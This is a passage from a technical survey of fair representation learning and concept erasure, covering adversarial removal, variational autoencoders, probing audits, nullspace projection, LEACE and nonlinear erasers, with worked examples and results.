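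If the adversary guesses B for marked people and A for the rest, it is wrong about 3.2% of A and 60% of B. The loss is 1 − 0.032 − 0.6 = 0.368, which equals the gap. For equalized odds, they also gave the adversary the label Y, averaged its error within each of the four combinations of group and label, and subtracted the sum of those averages from 2. On the Adult data, the loss designed for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap on that criterion was small. Results elsewhere were less consistent, which they attributed to unstable training.

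They also considered what the encoder should preserve when users' tasks are unknown. If it is trained for one task, the adversary tends to remove everything that task doesn't need. To make a reusable representation of health insurance records, they therefore replaced the prediction loss with a reconstruction loss, then trained ordinary classifiers on it to predict ten other medical conditions. Compared with four alternatives, their representation gave the smallest equalized-odds gap between age groups on seven of the ten tasks.

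### Removal without an adversary

The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues makes it wasteful to store the attribute. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a record and a decoder that rebuilds it. In the variational kind, the encoder produces a bell curve for each number in Z, and the number is drawn at random from that curve. A penalty grows as these curves depart from a standard curve that is the same for everyone, so storing information about a person increases the penalty.

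Louizos and colleagues supplied S, the attribute to be hidden, directly to the decoder. Suppose a record consists of four independent yes-or-no facts, one of which is race. If the decoder already has race, storing it in Z increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training tends to leave it out.

However, Z must also predict the label, and if Y is correlated with S, this can bring information about S back in. To counter this, they added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy:

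average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 · average similarity between A and B.

One common measure of similarity is exp(−distance²), which is 1 for identical points and close to zero for distant ones. In the earlier prototype example, where A's probabilities were 0 or 1 and B's were all 0.5, the sum is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.78, or about 0.13. The penalty is therefore above zero even though the two groups have the same average. With unlimited data, it is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. Louizos and colleagues trained on batches of 100 records, though, and random variation in a batch of that size can hide small differences.

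In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) matched distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that A's points would have to move to match B's. In the prototype example it is 0.5. They estimated it with a critic, a function that scores each point and is trained to make the groups' average scores as different as possible, with a limit on how steeply scores can change. They argued that reducing this distance ensures that no classifier can guess the attribute better than chance. This is true if the exact distance is zero, but their critic was linear, so it could detect only differences in averages and would have given the prototype example a distance of zero.

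Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, used the mutual information I(Z;S) itself as the attribute loss. It is very hard to calculate for a large network, so they minimized an upper limit:

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) + R − H(X|S).

I(Z;X) is how much Z reveals about the whole record, X. R is the decoder's error, in bits, when it rebuilds X from Z and S. H(X|S) is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known, and training cannot change it.

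In the example with four facts, H(X|S) is 3 bits. If Z stores all four facts, the limit is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 bit, which is the information about race. If Z stores only the other three facts, the limit is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. If Z stores nothing, the decoder's error is 3 bits and the limit is again 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, so the task loss is still needed to make Z store useful information.

An advantage of the bound is that a poor decoder makes the leakage look larger than it is, whereas a poor adversary makes it look smaller. But H(X|S) is usually unknown for real data, so developers can lower the bound without knowing its value. Another practical advantage is that this encoder needs S only during training, while the encoder of Louizos and colleagues needs S for every new person.

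Moyer and colleagues also tried hiding which digit appeared in an image of handwriting. Their decoder could redraw one digit as another with a similar slant and thickness, which suggests that Z kept much of the handwriting style.

### Why noise and rounding can remove what a smooth map cannot

A network can reduce any of these measured losses without removing the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues proved that if every layer of a network is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, then I(Z;S) equals I(X;S) at every layer. This is because someone could, in principle, work backwards from Z to the original record and learn everything it reveals about S.

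Suppose an encoder gives everyone in group A the value 0.500 and everyone in group B the value 0.501. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is only 0.001, and an adversary whose guesses change gradually with this value will struggle to tell them apart. But anyone who subtracts 0.5 and multiplies by 1,000 gets 0 for A and 1 for B.

If the data producer rounds these values to one decimal place, everyone has 0.5 and no later calculation can separate the groups. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, a 2026 paper on protecting sensitive inputs, notes that this kind of rounding, called quantization, destroys information "even for an omniscient attacker". But rounding hides the group only if both values round to the same number, so training has to move both groups into the same interval. Values of 0.549 and 0.551, for example, would become 0.5 and 0.6, which are further apart than before.

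If the producer instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the values 0.500 and 0.501, the best possible guesser is right only 50.2% of the time. The producer has to draw the noise once for each person and keep it, because someone who could obtain 160,000 independently noisy copies of the same person's value could average them and guess correctly about 98% of the time. Louizos and colleagues used random draws from their bell curves rather than the curves' centers, and found that the extra noise helped hide the attribute.

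The theorem has exceptions. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so can merge different inputs. The theorem also requires weights that keep different inputs distinct. A weight of exactly zero on a column can delete that column, but training may push a weight very close to zero without reaching it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that smooth one-to-one activation functions preserve all the information for almost all parameter settings.

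Measuring the true information exactly would not solve this problem. With discrete data, I(Z;S) changes only when different records merge or separate, so a small change to a parameter usually has no effect on it and training has no gradient to follow. An adversary's loss provides a gradient, but it measures how easily that adversary can extract the attribute.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) combined noise with extreme rounding in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*. Each neuron in one layer calculates a probability, then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. This let them calculate how much information each neuron carries about S. They used the sum over all neurons as the attribute loss, and argued that it is always at least as large as the information the whole layer carries about S.

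The sum over individual neurons can be lower than the information in the whole layer. In the earlier example, only the combination of renting and car ownership reveals the group. If one neuron records renting and another records car ownership, the sum is zero but the layer carries 1 bit. The researchers also tested a version that avoids this error by counting patterns of outputs to estimate the information in the whole layer. But 20 neurons have more than a million possible patterns, so reliable counts need a lot of data.

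### Which designs are still in use

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes fair representation learning as one of the most prominent approaches to reducing bias. Adversarial training is still common. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* applies gradient reversal to a general-purpose model for tables of data, and the guarantees that Luo and colleagues offered in 2025 also rely on an adversary.

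Klein and Nabi split the representation into two parts, one for the task and one to absorb the private attribute, and discard the second after training. When the attribute is a person's identity, their method focuses on making the adversary confuse people who look alike, because they are the hardest to tell apart by accident. They compare their results with those of Zemel's prototypes and the variational fair autoencoder, which are both still standard baselines.

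In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) reuse some of the older components, combining group prototypes with random features, which Louizos and colleagues had used to speed up their discrepancy penalty. But they remove the attribute by projecting the representation rather than by adding a loss. They object that earlier methods usually define removal as the failure of a particular adversary, probe or fairness penalty, so what counts as removed depends on which one the developer chose.

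## Why classifiers trained afterwards still find the attribute

Suppose a developer trains an encoder against an adversary that predicts an attribute such as race. If the two groups are the same size and the adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, the attribute seems to be gone from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this by freezing the finished encoder and training a probe, a new classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation. The probe did better than the adversary in every case they tried.

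### An adversary at 49% and a probe at 56%

The experiments used tweets for two tasks. In the sentiment task, a model judged whether a tweet was positive or negative after the researchers removed the emojis that determined the answer. In the mention task, it judged whether a tweet addressed another user, with the user names removed. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each reduced to two groups. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data by task label and attribute, so a blind guess at the attribute was right 50% of the time and knowing the task label didn't help.

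They trained each encoder twice, once for the task alone and once with an adversary and gradient reversal.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

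For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The probe reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same training and test tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for 56% accuracy on 10,000 test tweets, because the standard error is only half a point. By the limit that McNamara and colleagues proved, someone could use this probe to create a 12-point gap in approval rates between the groups, and the 63.1% probe to create a 26-point gap. A guess that is right 56% of the time carries only about 0.01 bits of mutual information, so a leakage figure that looks negligible in bits can still permit substantial discrimination.

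One possible explanation was that the encoder had removed the attributes only from the tweets it was trained on. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were still detectable even in the encoder's training data.

They then tried stronger adversaries:

- Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help with race. The best sizes lowered the probe's accuracy to 55.4% for gender and 54.3% for age.
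- Giving the adversary's loss more weight helped with gender and age but not race. At five times the usual weight, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing.
- Training against five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, though two adversaries had given 57.4%. With ten, the main task could not be learned at all.

No setting eliminated the leakage, and none was best for every attribute. In a dataset built so that 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% in the other class came from the other group, most of the larger adversaries left considerably more leakage than the standard one.

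### Defeating one opponent that keeps changing

The probe was no more powerful than the adversary, so the gap between them must have another cause. The most likely cause is that the adversary was trained on an encoder that kept changing, while the probe was trained on a fixed one.

Suppose one number in Z is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The adversary learns that positive means A. The reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong about everyone. Once the adversary relearns the rule, the encoder swaps the signs back. Over training, the adversary is right about half the time, yet Z still reveals everyone's group after every swap. Whenever the developer stops training, a fresh probe can learn the current rule. A real encoder outputs many numbers, so it can also move the information to a part of Z that the adversary isn't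 currently using.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues observed such a swap in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021). They penalized an encoder whenever its adversary gave a high probability to the correct group. When there were only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a probe could still recover the attribute.

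This account also suggests why five adversaries can work better than one big one. The five start from different random weights, so a change that defeats one may not defeat the others. The account is probably incomplete, though. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets their probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than those the probes disagreed on. They suspected that rare words had received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

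The same failure still occurs. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), Paul, Ferrari and colleagues trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as it would if the attributes were disappearing, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still recovered considerable information about them.

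### Does the leak extend to new people?

Elazar and four other researchers later published a critical follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett et al., 2019). The original gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. A probe might learn to associate a hobby with older users in this sample, even if that hobby is more common among younger people elsewhere. The researchers therefore took probes trained on the original data and tested them on other writers.

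On tweets by users held out from the same collection, the probes identified gender 53.7% of the time and age 53.5%. On a new set of 100 Twitter users, gender accuracy was 52.6%, not significantly above chance, and on hotel reviews both attributes were close to 50%. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Probes of the encoders trained without an adversary were barely more accurate on most of the new sources, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove.

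Race may be different, because Barrett and colleagues did not retest it and its labels were closely tied to dialect. An automatic method had assigned those labels using the writers' words as well as their locations. Barrett and colleagues also said that their results did not affect the original paper's main finding, that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove an attribute. Their results do limit what a probe's score on a random part of the same dataset can prove.

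### Information that depends on the reader

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an intercepted encrypted message reveals the sender's plans, because someone with enough computation could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts from a set V of guessers that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. Applied to a representation Z and a protected attribute S, the definitions are

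H_V(S|Z) = the lowest average of −log f(s|z) that any guesser f in V achieves,

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z),

where f(s|z) is the probability that the guesser gives to the correct group, and H_V(S) is the lowest loss for guessers in V that do not see Z. If V contains every possible guesser, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

The lender's columns for renting and car ownership, which identify the group only in combination, show the difference. A linear classifier can only add up weighted columns, so it does no better than a constant guess, and the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. Adding a column that records whether the two answers match, as they do only in group A, raises this information to 1 bit.

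Computation can therefore create usable information, though it cannot create mutual information. This undermines the promise that a cleaned representation can be reused safely. If I(Z;S) is zero, the data processing inequality guarantees that no later processing of Z can add information about race. If only I_V(Z→S) is zero, a recipient may be able to transform Z and then predict race with a guesser from the same set V. An adversary's loss is at best an estimate of usable information for one set of guessers, and it is a poor estimate while the adversary lags behind the encoder.

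Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated from samples, with a guaranteed margin of error that typically halves when the sample size quadruples. The margin is wider for more complex sets of guessers. A flexible probe can therefore find more than a simple one, but an auditor needs more data to trust its results.

### A search across eight methods

Cerrato and colleagues tested for the problem on a much larger scale, comparing eight methods on six datasets with about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated searches for a good probe. For each method, they first chose the settings that gave the best task predictions. They then retrained it with the removal weight γ at eleven values from 0 to 1, and ran an automated search for the best way to predict the attribute from the network's second-to-last layer.

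With four of the methods, classifiers trained afterwards came close to chance at finding the attribute when γ was high. Three of these methods used random draws. The fourth used coarse rounding without randomness, which suggests that rounding alone can be enough. With the four methods that used neither, including gradient reversal, the classifiers stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ. Zemel's prototype method was in this group, but the software library used in the tests releases each person's probabilities instead of drawing a prototype at random.

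Methods that made fair decisions could still leak the attribute through their representations. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, gradient reversal had the best balance of accuracy and parity of all eight methods, but a classifier could still predict ethnicity from its representation.

Cerrato and colleagues linked these results to their theorem that one-to-one networks preserve mutual information. The proof is short. If different inputs always have different representations, Z is simply X under other names, so H(Z) = H(X). For the same reason H(Z,S) = H(X,S), and subtracting H(S) from both sides gives H(Z|S) = H(X|S). Mutual information is the difference between the two uncertainties, so

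I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(X) − H(X|S) = I(X;S).

This explanation depends partly on assuming infinite precision, which no computer has. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, never reaches 1 in theory, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17. Inputs of 20 and 30 therefore give the same output.

The theorem also assumes that no layer maps different inputs to the same output, but ReLU layers can do this. When the researchers gave the gradient reversal network ReLU layers, the automated search still recovered the attribute about as well at high removal weights as at low ones. The theorem cannot explain that leak, and evidently a network that can discard information does not necessarily discard the right information.

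The paper also says the result holds when Z has fewer numbers than X. This isn't true in general, because a layer that turns two arbitrary numbers into one must map some different pairs to the same output. But it will usually be true in a finite dataset. If Z is income plus 0.37 times debt, two borrowers get the same value only when the difference in their incomes exactly offsets 0.37 times the difference in their debts, which may never happen among 1,000 people.

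But an encoder can keep 1,000 people distinct without revealing their race. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are independent and follow the same bell curve, and a person belongs to group A whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. An encoder that outputs x₁ + x₂ removes the attribute completely, because the sum of two such measurements is independent of their difference. Everyone in the file still has a different sum, so a lookup table of sums would give the right group for all 1,000 of them, but it would be useless for anyone new.

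The theorem matters more when the columns are yes-or-no answers. Twenty answers have about a million combinations, and a single suitably weighted sum can give each combination a different value, including those of future applicants. Even then, the theorem concerns mutual information, which a probe might not be able to use. The automated searches are therefore stronger evidence that these methods leak in practice than the proof is.

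### Better adversaries and added noise

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed Adversarial Scrubber in response to Elazar and Goldberg. They placed a small extra network, the scrubber, after the language model BERT, and trained both to make the adversary as uncertain as possible. A probe's score for race fell from 81.7 to 58.2, where 50 is the score for random guessing. Its score for gender fell from 68.6 to 48.6 and for age from 59.0 to 50.5, with almost no loss of performance on the mention task.

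They also measured how hard the attribute was to extract. A probe trains on 0.1% of the records and predicts the next batch, then trains on a larger share and predicts again, until it has used them all. The total loss, called the description length, is high if the probe needs many examples to learn the attribute. For race, the description length rose by 65%.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved that their training removes the attribute if the training converges and the adversary predicts the attribute as well as possible. The proof therefore doesn't cover an adversary that lags behind. The remaining leak for race suggests that at least one of these conditions did not hold. BERT's output, one step before the scrubber, still gave a score of 69.7, so a developer who released that layer instead would leak much more.

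Random noise can hide an attribute without having to defeat an adversary. In *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), one branch of an image model learns the task and another learns the protected attribute. The model adds heavy noise to the attribute branch, then joins the two branches. In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiling and the protected attribute was perceived gender. A probe identified gender from the attribute branch 99.0% of the time before the noise was added and 51.7% afterwards. On the joined representation it scored 52.1%, and a probe with ten hidden layers scored 52.4%.

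But the model draws new noise each time it runs, so someone who can submit the same photograph repeatedly can average the results. Averaging k copies divides the variance of the noise by k. With five copies of the noisy branch, the probe's accuracy on the joined representation rose to 63.6%, and with 50 it reached 92.5%.

A second weakness is that a recipient can remove the noise without averaging, by deleting the noisy half of the joined representation. The other half, the task branch, has no noise, and a probe predicted gender from it with 68.3% accuracy. The joined representation contains that entire branch, so the best possible classifier must do at least as well on it. The probe's 52.1% accuracy on the joined representation therefore reflects its failure to ignore hundreds of noisy numbers. Always guessing the larger group would probably have scored higher, since that group made up 57%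 of the training data.

### What an audit has to include

An auditor should try several kinds of probe, because no single kind is always the strongest. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face recognition, compared attackers on 196 settings of earlier removal methods. A neural network was the strongest on 127 of them, so an auditor who used only that probe would have understated the leak on the other 69. Reporting each probe's score separately also helps, because a combined attacker can score lower than one of its components. When *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) measured leakage among records with the same task label, a combined attacker reached AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648 on two encoders, while its neural network component alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

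The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even when there is nothing to find. *TEMPER* allowed for this by measuring how far scores rose by chance, and counted gender as hidden only if the score was below 52.5%.

The number of test records limits what an auditor can rule out. With 1,000 records from two equal groups, the 95% margin on a probe's accuracy is about plus or minus 3 points, which corresponds to a gap of 6 points between the groups' approval rates. With 10,000 records, the margin is about 1 point, or a gap of 2 points in approval rates. The probe also needs at least as much training data as a recipient could collect. If its accuracy is still rising after it has used all the available data, someone with more data will probably do better.

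Given Barrett and colleagues' results, the probe should be tested on records of people it has not seen, preferably from another source as well. A leak confined to one sample can still matter if the producer releases that sample. A recipient who knows the race of half the people in the file could use the leak to infer the race of the rest.

The audit has to cover everything the producer hands over. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined the internal vectors of language models that write summaries. Training had made gender harder for a probe to read from the vector for the last word or word fragment. But the probe was still right at least 99.5% of the time when it used the average vector over the whole text, which the training had not targeted.

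A probe that scores above chance shows that a model's representation contains the attribute, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), probes detected the attribute about as well in an image model trained on balanced data as in models trained on skewed data, even though the balanced model was much more accurate on its worst-performing group.

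A score at chance shows only that these probes, with this much data, found no leak larger than the margin of error. It does not limit how much another probe could find. Auditors can catch some failures by probing parts of a representation separately, as the noisy photographs show, or by testing on data where they already know how much information about the attribute the data contains, as Cerrato and colleagues recommend.

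An auditor can do better in one case, when Z has only a few possible values, like the clean code's "high" and "low". The auditor can then count how often each value occurs in each group. Apart from sampling error, those counts determine how well the best possible guesser can do, so a more powerful probe would find nothing more.

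## Erasing an attribute from a finished representation

Often the representation already exists. A developer who downloads a language model may not be able to retrain it against an adversary, but can still edit the lists of numbers it produces. Researchers call this concept erasure. It needs examples labelled with the attribute, but usually no particular task. (Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge of a subject, changes the model itself.)

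### Subtracting a gender direction

A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" points in roughly the same direction as the difference between "man" and "woman". In 2016, Bolukbasi and four colleagues proposed finding this gender direction and subtracting it from words that should be neutral. If g is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v is a word's vector, the new vector is

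v′ = v − (v · g) g,

where v · g measures how far the word leans along g. Afterwards, "nurse" and "captain" lean neither way.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods of removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both substantially reduced bias as their developers had defined it. But the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover gender from those distances.

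For example, suppose three numbers represent each word, and the first is its position along the gender direction. Let "nurse" be (−1, 3, 0), "receptionist" (−1, 3, 1) and "captain" (1, 0, 3). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" at a distance of 1 from "receptionist" and 4.2 from "captain". Anyone who knows that "nurse" is stereotypically female can then guess the same about "receptionist". The other two numbers are proxies for gender, and a test that measures only the deleted direction will miss them.

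### Removing one classifier's direction after another

Ravfogel and four colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, replaced the single direction with a search in 2020. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Take the classifier's weights as a direction, and subtract each person's component along it. This classifier now gives everyone the same score.
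3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the larger group.

This can remove far more than necessary. Suppose a lender's representation has two numbers, income and savings, each measured from its overall average. Group A has a higher average income than group B, but their average savings are the same. Income has a variance of 2, savings has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. A classifier fitted by least squares to predict group membership then scores people by income minus savings, because someone whose income is high for their savings is more likely to be in A.

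Subtracting that direction replaces both numbers with their average, (income + savings)/2. This average still differs between the groups because income does, so the second classifier also succeeds. The second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves both numbers at zero for everyone. The lender has lost the savings figure, even though average savings were the same in both groups.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measured this waste by erasing each word's part of speech from BERT's representations. Nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for their own method, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

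### Equal averages and the smallest edit

That method aims at linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, such as squared error or log loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average representation.

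Equal group averages are sufficient because the loss is convex, so moving everyone in a group to the group's average point cannot raise a linear predictor's loss. If the averages are equal, this puts everyone at the same point, where the predictor can only make a constant guess. No linear predictor can therefore beat the best constant guess on the original data.

Equal averages are also necessary. Start with a constant guess p, the share of people in group A, and give the representation a small weight. The log loss changes at the rate

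−p(1 − p) · (m_A − m_B),

where m_A and m_B are the group averages. Unless they are equal, a small weight in the right direction makes the prediction better than the constant guess.

An eraser therefore only has to equalize the averages. Among all maps that consist of a linear transformation and a shift, least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes the smallest mean squared change:

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ).

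- z is one person's representation, and μ is the average over everyone.
- W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It is the pseudoinverse of the square root of the representation's covariance matrix.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ contains the covariance of each number in the representation with each group label. With two groups, P keeps only the direction in which the whitened group averages differ.
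- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening. (A pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse where one exists, and a substitute where it does not.)

For the lender, the formula gives r(income, savings) = (savings, savings). It keeps savings unchanged and replaces income with the value predicted from savings. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 if income were set to zero.

Both edited files contain the same information, though, because both depend only on savings. In general, LEACE discards at least as much information as a plain projection that deletes the same differences between averages. Its advantage is that the result stays close to the original, which helps when a later part of the model already depends on representations in that form.

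Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of language models, fitting each eraser on data that had already passed through the earlier erasers. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older erasure method that did not adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their frequencies alone. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

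### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose group A lies on a circle of radius 1 and group B on a circle of radius 3 around the same center, with points spread evenly on each. The two groups have the same average, so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. If the groups are the same size, a fitted logistic probe gives every point a 50% probability of being in A. But the squared distance from the center is 1 in A and 9 in B, so anyone who calculates it can tell which group each point belongs to.

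Even a lender restricted to linear scores could discriminate. If it approves everyone to the right of the inner circle, it approves 39% of B and nobody in A. Linear guardedness makes the average score equal in both groups, but the lender approves people whose scores are above a cut-off, and the share who qualify can differ between groups.

For an extreme example, suppose all of A is at 0, 90% of B is at 1 and the other 10% of B is at −9, so that both averages are 0. A logistic probe again returns a constant, yet guessing B for every value above 0.5 is right 95% of the time. A random member of B also has a higher value than a random member of A 90% of the time, an AUC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes this gap between equal averages and AUC. An auditor should therefore not treat a constant logistic probe as proof that no linear score can separate the groups.

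The guarantee can also fail when one classifier feeds another. Suppose the representation is a single number z, which is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for half of group B and 1 for the other half. A linear classifier sorts people into three types of job by scoring the types −z, 0.5 and z and choosing the highest. It assigns everyone in A to the second type and everyone in B to the first or third, so a second classifier can identify each person's group from the job type alone.

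Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied this problem in 2023 under the name log-linear guardedness. Converting the first classifier's scores into probabilities, or picking the highest score, is nonlinear, so information hidden from that classifier can be recovered from its output. Neural networks also apply nonlinear functions between layers, so an attribute guarded at one layer may still be readable at the next.

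Equal averages are sometimes enough. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* that if both groups' data follow multidimensional bell curves with the same covariances, a projection that equalizes their averages makes the representation independent of the group, so no classifier can use it to predict the group. For other data, there may be no linear projection of the required size that removes all information about the group.

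They also offered developers a way to trade fairness for accuracy by attaching an ordinary representation multiplied by a small number. Classifiers with a penalty on large weights will struggle to use the attached part. As the paper acknowledges, however, that part still contains all the original information, and a recipient can restore it by dividing by the same number.

### Erasing with one kernel and reading with another

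The obvious remedy for the two circles is to add squared distance as a third number and equalize its average too. Kernel methods generalize this by using a similarity function, called a kernel, in place of a large set of nonlinear features, so a developer can erase linearly among those features without listing them.

The guarantee still covers only linear predictors that use those features. Suppose half of group A has z = −1 and half has z = 1. In group B, three quarters have z = 0, one eighth have z = −2 and one eighth have z = 2. The averages of z, z² and z³ are 0, 1 and 0 in both groups, so an eraser that works with these three features changes nothing. But the average of z⁴ is 1 in A and 4 in B, and anyone who sees z can identify every person's group.

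Belrose and colleagues report that, in earlier attempts at kernel erasure, erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well in practice against others. They conjecture that no feasible edit can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and a developer who cannot find it would have trouble removing it.

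### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much an eraser can preserve if it hides the attribute completely. Let X be the original representation, Z the erased one and S the attribute, which the paper calls A. They assume that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one group, so X reveals S exactly. If I(Z;S) = 0, then

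I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|S) ≤ H(X|S).

Because X determines S, Z's information about X is the sum of its information about the group S, which is zero here, and its information about X once the group is known. The second part cannot exceed H(X|S), the uncertainty about X that remains within the groups. In general, an eraser that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X|S) bits about the group.

The paper's example has two groups, each with two equally likely points. Identifying a point takes 2 bits, and one of those bits specifies the group, so H(X|S) is 1 bit. An eraser reaches this limit by mapping the first point of each group to one value and the second point of each to another.

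The limit is on how many bits an eraser can keep, regardless of what those bits are useful for. Suppose the first point in each group stands for good payers and the second for defaulters. An eraser could instead pair A's good payers with B's defaulters. It would also keep 1 bit and hide the group perfectly, but a lender who doesn't know the group could no longer tell who will repay.

Simple pairing works only when the groups' probabilities match, in some order. The paper says that other groups cannot reach the limit, but they can if the eraser is allowed to choose at random among extra values. Let A's two points have probabilities of 50% and 50%, and B's 80% and 20%. The eraser uses three values:

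| Original point | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first (50%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A, second (50%) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| B, first (80%) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| B, second (20%) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The three values occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in both groups, so the group can't be inferred from the value. Someone who knows the group can still work out the original point from the value. The eraser therefore keeps all of H(X|S), which is about 0.86 bits if the groups are the same size.

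On artificial data, the paper's own algorithm reached the limit only when the groups' probabilities matched. In the same tests, nullspace projection and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the attribute, while two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the attribute but made the representation much less useful. On real embeddings, the algorithm has to estimate the groups' distributions from samples, and errors in those estimates can leak the attribute.

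### Nonlinear erasers in 2026

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove nonlinear dependence directly. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K is a table of the similarities between the n people's representations, L is the same for their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people with similar representations also tend to share the attribute. For two groups, it is proportional to the maximum mean discrepancy that Louizos and colleagues used as a penalty, so with a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is also zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent.

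Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between Z and S while keeping Z dependent on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. It then looks for features of Z that make the useful information easier to access while staying uncorrelated with S, and passes them to the next encoder.

The tests covered Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment and mention tasks, with race as the attribute, and Bias in Bios, about 400,000 short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. On versions of BERT adapted to each task, probes scored 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods and close to chance after Obliviator.

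Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept the HSIC penalty but simplified the rest. They train an encoder together with a decoder that receives the attribute separately, as in the variational fair autoencoder, and minimize

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z,S).

If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, then Z provably keeps H(X|S) of information, the most that any perfect eraser can keep. The theory assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which is rarely true of professions and gender. It also doesn't establish whether training will achieve perfect reconstruction and independence.

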